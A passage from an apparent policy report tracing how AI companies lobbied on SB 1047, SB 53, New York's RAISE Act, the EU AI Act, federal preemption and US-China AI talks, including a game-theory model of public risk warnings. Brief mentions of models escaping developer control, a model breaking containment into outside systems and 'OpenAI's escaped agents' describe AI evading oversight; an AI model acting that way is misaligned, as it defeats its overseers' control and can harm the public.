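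Anthropic probably doesn't deserve all of that credit. *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August*, a news report from that week, described the concessions as an effort to appease critics such as OpenAI, Meta and Google. The senior Democrat on the US House science committee had also written to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). And Wiener had a reason to name Anthropic in particular, because a leading AI company's approval made it harder for opponents to call the bill unworkable.

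Even a single number in a bill can be difficult to trace to one company. Anthropic wanted a modified version of an existing model to count as a new model only if the modification cost at least $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever was greater. The final bill required a cost of at least $10 million and a minimum amount of computing, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of AI laws. It matched Anthropic's $10 million but left out the 10% rule, which would have raised the threshold to $100 million for an original that cost $1 billion. But Wiener had also been making changes for open-source developers, who often modify other people's models, according to his statement in Zeff (2024), *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*.

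### The veto and SB 53

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) argued for federal rules instead. Wiener answered that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). A letter that criticises no provision gives a legislator nothing to amend, so it could succeed only by helping to stop the bill.

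The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* from Scott Wiener's office, but Newsom vetoed it in September. OpenAI wanted this outcome, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had asked Newsom for a veto. Newsom's stated reason differed from theirs and, taken literally, was an argument for regulating more models. He said that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

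SB 53 casts doubt on Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047. The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations by developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so it leaves out small developers however dangerous their models are. An earlier version required the attorney general to propose ways of covering small developers if they posed a serious risk, but legislators dropped that clause, and Newsom still signed the bill. He therefore probably cared more about the burden SB 1047 placed on companies than about the range of models it covered.

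Some Democrats in Congress also complained about that burden. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said SB 1047 would stifle innovation, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). Even after the August amendments, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published a letter saying the bill still had "substantial problems". A governor might well have vetoed the bill to avoid a quarrel within his own party.

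SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. This is close to what Anthropic proposed in 2024, but the law omits the liability for catastrophes that the company had also requested. It includes the 15-day reporting deadline that Anthropic had failed to get into SB 1047. The deadline may have come from Anthropic's letter, but the EU's code of practice for AI developers also uses 15 days for some incidents.

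Companies influenced SB 53 more through the safety policies they had already written than through endorsements. Scott Wiener's office said that the bill "codifies" voluntary commitments by developers including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A law of this kind adds little burden for companies that keep such commitments, but it binds companies that might otherwise abandon them. Anthropic argued that without the law, competition could push laboratories to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. The company endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed, the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED, but the endorsement alone shows only that it agreed with the bill.

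The removal of a requirement to hire outside evaluators shows industry pressure more clearly. Legislators added the requirement in July 2025 and deleted it before the final vote. An expert group that Newsom had set up after the veto favoured outside evaluations in its June 2025 report, so the group's advice cannot explain the deletion. CSIS links the deletion to industry opposition in general but does not name a company that asked for it.

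### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. A New York governor can sign a bill on condition that the legislature later passes agreed amendments, so the final law may differ considerably from the bill legislators first passed.

Several changes to the law helped companies. An earlier version covered models that cost at least $100 million to train. It also covered "distilled" models, which learn from a larger model's outputs, if they cost at least $5 million. The final law dropped the reference to distillation and adopted California's revenue threshold of $500 million. It also removed protection for whistleblowers and compulsory outside audits, which CSIS says met "fierce opposition".

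Other changes made New York's law stricter. The number of deaths that counts as a catastrophe fell from 100 to 50, and the final text added the danger of humans losing control of a model. The state also kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents instead of adopting California's 15 days.

Companies had little apparent reason to ask for the stricter provisions. A simpler explanation for most of the changes in both directions is that New York copied California's SB 53, which had become law three months earlier. Companies that operate in both states gain from matching laws and may have asked for them, but the match alone does not show that they did. Copying doesn't explain the loss of whistleblower protection, because SB 53 includes it. Hochul was also under pressure from Washington, since President Trump had ordered officials that same month to challenge strict state AI laws. RAISE moved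 partly in the industry's direction, but this evidence doesn't show that a particular company caused the changes.

Companies do not always get audit requirements removed. In 2026, Illinois approved SB 315, which requires outside evaluations. OpenAI later objected to the AI provisions of a Massachusetts bill that Anthropic supported, and suggested that legislators consider a requirement similar to Illinois's, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

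### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, regulated AI mainly by its use. Software for screening job applicants, for example, would be "high-risk" and face strict rules. In 2022, while European legislators were deciding how to treat systems with many uses, OpenAI sent officials a paper that TIME magazine published the following year. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it for high-risk purposes.

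The final Act, from 2024, does not treat general-purpose models as high-risk simply because they have many uses, but it does require their developers to provide technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. OpenAI got the classification it wanted, but its paper may have made little difference. Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments, and CSIS found that EU governments were reluctant from the outset to regulate such models.

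In November 2023, shortly before the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for these models with codes of conduct that would carry no penalties at first. France had Mistral AI and Germany had Aleph Alpha, young companies that hoped to compete with the American laboratories. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, was helping Mistral, so the company had access to the government. But ministers who want a successful national AI company may oppose strict rules without being lobbied.

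The three governments lost on the main point, because the Act's duties are binding. However, developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which is close to the method the governments wanted. The strictest duties apply automatically only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and no European model was known to have reached that level at the time.

Outside evaluation was controversial again when experts drafted the code. Companies said that requiring it went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the working group on reducing technical risks, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final code requires outside evaluators, but makes exceptions for models similar to one already considered safe and for companies that cannot find a suitable evaluator.

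Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed all of it. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked the European Commission to pause the EU AI Act's main obligations for two years. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule that August. In November the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, in some cases from August 2026 until as late as December 2027. This partly met the executives' request, but the Commission also proposed the delay because the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late.

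### Attempts to override state laws

In the United States, the industry's largest request has been that Congress override state AI laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that this would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), some $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The group also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

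Congress has so far refused to preempt state AI laws. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. Anthropic had lobbied members of Congress against the ban, according to *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025), but its lobbying can hardly have decided such a lopsided vote. Republicans later failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, and in March 2026 they hoped to add it to a package on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*.

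Trump meanwhile tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and cut off some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. A president cannot repeal a state law, but a state may rewrite its law in response to a lawsuit. On 9 April 2026 xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Colorado agreed to pause enforcement.

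Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the original Act on 14 May, before any court had decided the suits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group, said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuit probably helped xAI get much of what it wanted, but Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original Act in 2025 and might have rewritten it anyway.

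A federal bill changed more in response to the industry's critics. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that combined binding safety duties with a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet but thought its preemption of state laws would make it do more harm than good. Roll Call (2026) reported that Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" and that his group ran advertisements aimed at Trahan in her home state.

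On 23 July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose narrower preemption would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in just three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. One supporter, Nat Purser, credited the improvement to "substantial engagement and feedback" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Critics had publicly made specific objections, and the text changed within weeks to meet some of them.

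After the November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, Trahan proposed larger changes. Her outline, published on 19 November, would make the federal law a minimum and allow stricter state laws to remain in force. For example, if the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days, New York could keep its 72-hour rule. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

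### Anthropic's own bill

Anthropic also wrote its own federal bill and showed it to a small number of congressional offices. Politico published the bill on 16 October 2026. It would have independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, periodically examine each laboratory and its frontier models, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The laboratory could pay its evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, but no agency could suspend it alone.

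The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that these conditions would exclude a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, as well as AI-powered fraud.

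Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, the main bill already before Congress. The table uses the July version of that bill, as described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office.

| Subject | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Need a government licence | Register with the government |
| Who can suspend a model | The commerce secretary, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
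| Harm that justifies suspension | At least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Sources of danger | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons; serious crimes by a model acting alone; loss of control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |
| Power to write detailed rules | Yes, including minimum standards for safety plans | Almost none |
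| State laws | No new duties on risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports | Overrides state rules on the same three subjects |

The main difference between the two bills is whether officials or the company must go to court first. If an evaluator found a model about to escape its developer's control, the commerce secretary could suspend it immediately under FRONTIER, and the developer could then challenge the order. Under Anthropic's draft, the developer could keep running the model until officials had persuaded a judge. The level of harm is almost identical in the two bills, so it cannot explain why advocates thought Anthropic's was weaker.

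A judge might also be hard to persuade. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said officials would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. Calvin also thought the draft would end states' power to suspend a model, which could make dangerous models harder to stop than they are under existing law. His comments appear in the blogger thezvi's post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

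Charlie Bullock, who had criticised the June draft, called Anthropic's bill "pretty reasonable". He preferred its rules on evaluators' access to information to FRONTIER's, but considered it weaker on emergency powers and rulemaking. He also criticised it for not requiring evaluators to be licensed, because they could compete for customers by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.

Bullock also gave the best defence of weakening these powers, which is that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse them most easily. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, since the government had forced it to withdraw two models in June and had designated it a supply-chain risk. Fear of abuse justifies a quick review by a judge, but it is a weaker reason for leaving evaluators unlicensed.

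Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, argued that the October draft bill did not meet a standard Anthropic had set. In June, Anthropic (2026) had said that Congress should override state laws only with federal rules at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's policy framework. The framework proposed exploring licences for evaluators and listed automated AI research as a danger, in addition to the three in the draft. The draft did neither, so Bores seems to be right. But Anthropic had already listed going through the courts as an option in June, so that part of the draft was not a retreat from its earlier position.

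Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to the critics in a statement quoted in thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. He promised clearer wording on preemption so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. He defended the court's role but accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said the threshold for harm came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it.

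Cimino also pointed to two additions made after the summer's security incidents. One would let a court halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model. This improved on Anthropic's June framework, but FRONTIER already let the government restrict internal use. The other would require companies to report a model that broke containment and got into outside systems.

Anthropic and its critics disagree partly about how to bargain. Cimino said that some members of Congress would hesitate to pass any AI law that did not limit regulation at the state or federal level, so a proposal had to offer them something. The blogger replied that a circulated bill is a request, and that opening with a compromise weakens the final result. The elections strengthened the critics' argument but did not settle the disagreement. Democrats will have 56 senators and would need 60, so some Republicans will still have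 to agree.

### Which requests succeeded

| Who asked | Request | Result by early December 2026 | Evidence that the request mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Count the quality of safety plans in liability under SB 1047 | Granted, in a bill that never became law | Strong: a written request, and the sponsor credited the company's amendments |
| OpenAI, U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Stop SB 1047 | Granted | Moderate: Newsom gave a different reason |
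| Anthropic | Allow 15 days for incident reports in California | Refused in 2024, granted in SB 53 | Weak: the EU's code has a similar deadline |
| Anthropic | Reject the ten-year ban on state AI laws | Granted | Weak: 99 senators voted to remove it |
| Anthropic | Abolish SB 1047's Frontier Model Division | Partly granted: another agency got some of its powers | Strong: a written request, and the sponsor credited the company's amendments |
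| OpenAI | Do not treat general-purpose AI as high-risk in itself | Partly granted: the EU gave it separate duties | Weak: other companies and governments held similar views |
| AI companies | Limit compulsory outside evaluation in the EU's code | Partly granted: two exceptions | Moderate: the objections came before the final version |
| European executives | Pause the EU's AI Act for two years | Partly granted: the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses | Moderate: technical standards were also late |
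| xAI | Block Colorado's AI Act | Partly granted: the state passed a narrower law | Moderate: the state had already postponed the Act |
| Anthropic | Drop identity checks on cloud customers from SB 1047 | Refused | Not applicable |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association | Veto Connecticut's 2026 AI law | Refused: the governor signed it | Not applicable |
| OpenAI, Google and trade groups | Override state AI laws through Congress | Refused so far | Not applicable |
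| Anthropic | Pass its own federal bill | Not adopted | Not applicable |

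## How companies deal with rival governments

Some AI companies need decisions from two governments that distrust each other. Nvidia can sell an advanced chip in China only if Washington licenses the export and Beijing lets Chinese companies buy it. American developers who want AI to advance more slowly need both governments to agree, because neither is likely to accept limits alone. Officials in each country can also read what a company says publicly in the other, and this affects how much of it they should believe.

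### One message, two listeners

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) adds a second listener to the cheap-talk model, in which a speaker gives advice that nobody can check. In this version, the second listener can make the speaker more or less honest with the first.

Suppose an American AI company knows whether a newly discovered danger is serious or minor. If Beijing believes it is serious, Chinese developers will have to slow down, which is worth $3 billion to the company either way. If Washington believes it is serious, the company will face strict testing. The testing costs the company $5 billion if the danger is minor, but only $1 billion if the danger is serious, because it then also prevents an expensive accident.

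| Who believes the company when it says "serious" | Company's gain if the danger is serious | Company's gain if the danger is minor |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing only | +$3 billion | +$3 billion |
| Washington only | −$1 billion | −$5 billion |
| Both | +$2 billion | −$2 billion |

If the company spoke to each government privately, it would always tell Beijing that the danger was serious and Washington that it was minor, so neither would learn anything from it. In public, it has to tell both the same thing, and it gains $2 billion by reporting a serious danger but loses $2 billion by exaggerating a minor one. It therefore tells the truth, and both governments can believe it.

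With other numbers, having Beijing listen too makes the company's warnings less reliable. Suppose testing is worth $1 billion to the company when the danger is serious and costs it $2 billion when the danger is minor. The company would tell Washington the truth in private. In public, it would gain $1 billion even by exaggerating a minor danger, because Beijing would also hear the warning, so Washington could no longer trust what the company said.

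These examples allow only two possible facts. With two, a company that would be honest with each government separately would also be honest with both together, because its incentives to be honest with each add up. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, allowed three possible facts and found cases where private messages carry information but no public message is credible. Making companies speak in public therefore does not always work.

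The first example also works only if Beijing expects Washington to act on the warning. If Washington would never require testing, the company risks nothing at home by giving the warning, and Beijing has no more reason to believe a public warning than a private one. The situation was fairly close to this in September 2026. On the day he received Xi Jinping at the White House, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", a Chinese government spokesperson dismissed the proposal as unfair and an attempt to hold back Chinese competition, according to WVIA's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026). That response fits the model, but Chinese officials might have rejected any proposal to slow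 down anyway while their companies were behind.

### Nvidia in Washington and Beijing

Nvidia once had about 95% of China's market for advanced chips, and China supplied 13% of its revenue, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). American export controls began to close that market in 2022. In April 2025 Washington also restricted the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed for China, but soon allowed sales again. Beijing saw the reversal as a gesture of good faith in trade talks, according to Hindustan Times' *How China Is Girding for an AI Battle With the U.S*. Nvidia wanted the reversal, but the trade talks could explain it even without lobbying.

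That October, after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said Nvidia would have to hold its own talks with Chinese officials to "see what's possible". The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025) adds that China's commerce ministry spoke of a consensus on handling "individual cases" but did not name a company. Nvidia was therefore partly responsible for negotiating with China about a product that the US government controlled.

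In Washington, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for months that keeping American chipmakers out of China helped their Chinese competitors. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20. The Commerce Department issued the formal rule in January. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes several conditions: shipments to China could not exceed half of those to American customers, a third party had to test the chips in the United States, and the chips faced a 25% tariff as they passed through the country. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

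The arguments that persuaded Washington to allow H200 sales gave Beijing reasons to refuse them. American officials seem to have concluded that selling the H200 could slow China's push for chip independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Chinese officials who wanted that independence would therefore want to limit purchases. Washington also required the chips to pass through the United States so it could inspect them and collect its tariff, but Beijing reportedly worried that chips taking this route might contain hidden vulnerabilities, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

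By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had not delivered any. One source told Reuters that the buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. Huang joined Trump's trip to China that month at the last minute, boarding the president's plane in Alaska. He told Chinese state television that he hoped the two leaders would build on their good relationship, which was a safe thing to say to both governments.

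Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why or saying whether it would resume. Three days later the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, blamed a "paucity of orders" from the Chinese, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Financial Express reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, and that around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China. The chips in Hong Kong suggest that Beijing's import restrictions mattered more than any lack of interest among Chinese companies.

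Nvidia's position in Washington had weakened too. On 16 November the administration moved to limit chip sales to foreign data centres that planned to give Chinese companies remote access. Huang had lost his job the week before, after reports about his private life. The reports described a relationship with a woman whom US authorities were investigating for possibly helping Chinese intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Beijing denied trying to spy on him. Nvidia had relied heavily on Huang's personal relationship with Trump. After he left, its board set up a committee on national security and export controls.

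### Competing with China and asking for its help

Anthropic has asked the US government to keep China behind in AI, and has also asked the world's governments, including China's, to cooperate. In *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, the company says democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor that could close the gap. He also said that in September 2025 Anthropic had become the only frontier developer to refuse service to majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world.

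On 23 September 2026, Amodei told the UN Security Council, where China is a permanent member, that "no company and no nation can manage this alone". He called for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, ways to verify compliance, and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

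The two positions are compatible. A country with a large lead can slow down without falling behind, and its rival may have more reason to negotiate. Bessent made a similar argument in May, saying he did not think there would be any talks on AI if China were ahead, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. But a Chinese official could reasonably object that Anthropic wants to deny China chips and then have everyone slow down while China is behind. The company would probably need to offer a limit that burdened American companies more than Chinese ones before Beijing saw its appeal as disinterested.

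OpenAI's two messages are harder to reconcile. In March 2025 it told the White House that America's lead over China was narrowing and used this to argue for overriding state laws. At the Security Council, Altman called for fast, shared incident reports and said that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) points out that Altman's statement about slowing down undercuts the industry's usual claim that it is in a race it cannot escape. A company might still prefer a pause it chooses to a delay a state imposes. But if OpenAI can pause, it needs a better reason than China's progress to oppose a rule that would cause a similar delay.

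Yoshua Bengio, who also addressed the council, said the race was "the product of choices" the companies had made, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. This oversimplifies the position of any single company, since its rivals may carry on if it stops. The criticism is fairer when applied to the companies as a group, especially when they ask governments to treat the race as inevitable.

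The cooperation that Amodei and Altman want would also suit their businesses. Roytburg notes that well-funded companies could most easily afford extensive testing and verification. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told the same meeting that the greater danger was a few companies and countries controlling AI. A Chinese open model had helped his company against OpenAI's escaped agents. Pakistan warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology", a complaint that applies to both chip controls and rules against open models.

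### Unofficial talks

A track-two dialogue is an unofficial meeting between experts from rival countries, which officials may follow but do not conduct. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met Chinese experts at two such meetings in Geneva, in July and October 2023. The Chinese experts came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. The Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, convened the meetings with the knowledge of American, British and Chinese officials.

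Participants discussed technical cooperation and investment in safety research. They told the newspaper that their proposals had contributed to discussions around a Security Council meeting in July 2023 and the British AI summit that November. Their account is modest evidence that officials used the talks, because they had reason to think their own work important and identified no text that changed.

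Scientists have gone further in a separate series of meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, American, Canadian, Chinese and other researchers agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. The agreement was not binding, and academics could probably reach it more easily than companies because it did not require them to reveal or give up a product.

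Companies become much more cautious when someone asks for access to a model. Anthropic refused to let a Chinese think tank use Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, according to New York Times reporting cited in Semafor's *Can the US and China really talk AI?*. Mythos could have helped the think tank study a shared danger but could also have helped someone attack American computer networks.

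### Chinese companies and their own government

Chinese companies don't file lobbying reports like those in the US, so most evidence about their private dealings with officials comes from anonymous sources. Those sources often describe ministries seeking information from companies. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reported that after Trump approved sales of the H200 to China, the country's economic planning agency and industry ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many of the chips they wanted and what for. Officials were considering whether to make buyers invest in Chinese chips as well.

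Meetings like these give companies a chance to influence policy, since the ministries need their help to estimate demand. But government advice can override the companies' commercial wishes. Chinese developers ordered Nvidia's chips but held back when the government advised them to.

Companies also ask ministries for guidance. In 2026 Chinese developers asked the industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its answers for training, according to one source in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters report. The ministry had mixed interests because Beijing encourages this kind of training, known as distillation, to make AI cheaper for factories, but also has to handle American complaints about it.

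State-backed researchers can reach more senior officials. *China is falling behind US in AI race, Chinese premier warned* (Mendoza, 2024) reports that in March 2024 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, told Premier Li Qiang that China had "a serious lack of self-sufficiency" in AI and relied heavily on Meta's Llama models. Li promised developers more support and a more relaxed environment. An American company would find the argument familiar, because fear of falling behind a rival sways officials in Washington as well as Beijing.

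In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which is overseen by a research institute under the industry ministry. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and be more open about what their models can do. These promises resemble voluntary commitments by Western developers. A Chinese company may have more reason to keep its promises because it depends on the same ministry in many other ways, but outsiders can do little to check whether it keeps them.

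The China AI Safety and Development Association is the nearest Chinese equivalent to an AI safety institute. It began in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, as a network of universities and state-backed research bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy. One of its main purposes was to represent China in international discussions. It gives foreign safety institutes a Chinese counterpart, but as a network it cannot make commitments for the Chinese government or speak for DeepSeek.

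In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the danger of humans losing control of AI. The party uses *Qiushi* to explain its thinking to officials, so the essay is better evidence than any company's pledge that the party takes the danger seriously. It does not show that companies persuaded the party, because Chinese scientists had been giving similar warnings for years.

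### The official talks of 2026

AI became a regular subject of talks between the US and Chinese governments in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing. Bessent said the two governments would set up a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. He said the US government was consulting Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about such models and called the companies "very good partners". Later that month, Beijing confirmed plans for a formal dialogue, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

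American and Chinese officials argued about distillation at a meeting in Chengdu in July. The Americans warned that some Chinese collection of model outputs might be intellectual property theft. The Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitment. Distillation matters commercially to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose terms restrict using their models to train competitors. On 27 July China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models too, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

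Relations had not improved by September. On the 8th, US security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and others of extracting billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from American models, possibly with the Chinese government's knowledge. The same day, Bessent said that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else would matter", according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*.

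On 20 September Bessent and Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Greer said they did not discuss chip export controls, although Beijing had long wanted to reopen the issue. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) also cites a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that the Americans planned to ask laboratories on both sides to share information about threats. The meeting took place at the headquarters of JPMorgan, which lent the rooms but did not take part.

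Amodei asked the Security Council for a global alert system three days after Bessent's proposal, so his speech cannot have inspired it. The Treasury had been consulting Anthropic since at least May, so the company might have suggested something similar in private, but there is no public evidence either way.

During Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the two governments established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next session due by November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Since the two governments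 described this conversation about a name so differently, they could easily disagree about what counts as an incident.

Altman, Huang, Elon Musk and other American executives attended the state dinner that later led to the Accord. The Chinese side brought only a small group of diplomats, according to Le360's *Les États-Unis et la Chine ouvrent «un canal de communication» sur l’IA* (2026), so the American executives had access to both leaders but no chance to talk to Chinese developers.

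The incident channel was still mostly a plan several weeks later. On 3 October, Washington had yet to propose the notification system, according to Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026). On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep them under human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). Trump had ruled out closer cooperation after the summit, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

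Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi wanted the countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. In 2024 President Biden and Xi made a narrower promise about human control of nuclear weapons. Both governments put that promise in writing, which makes it much harder to deny than the newer understanding.

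Companies influenced these talks mainly from outside. They advised the Treasury, and much of the agenda came from their products and complaints. Huang travelled with the American delegation in May, but he was there to sell chips, and none of these reports describes an AI developer negotiating over safety.

### Agreements with other countries

OpenAI has made its own agreements with countries friendly to the United States, or at least not aligned with China. In May 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offers to help governments build data centres and provide ChatGPT to their citizens. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, the company's data centre project. The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI and several other companies planned a one-gigawatt group of data centres. The project depends on American permission to export the chips.

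OpenAI's July 2025 agreement with Britain has more to do with safety. It covers possible investment and the use of AI in public services, but also promises more sharing of technical information with the government, building on OpenAI's existing work with UK AISI. The agreement is not legally binding. Britain could use the information because it already had a safety institute. A country without one would probably get a data centre and a chatbot, and have to rely on OpenAI's own account of the risks.

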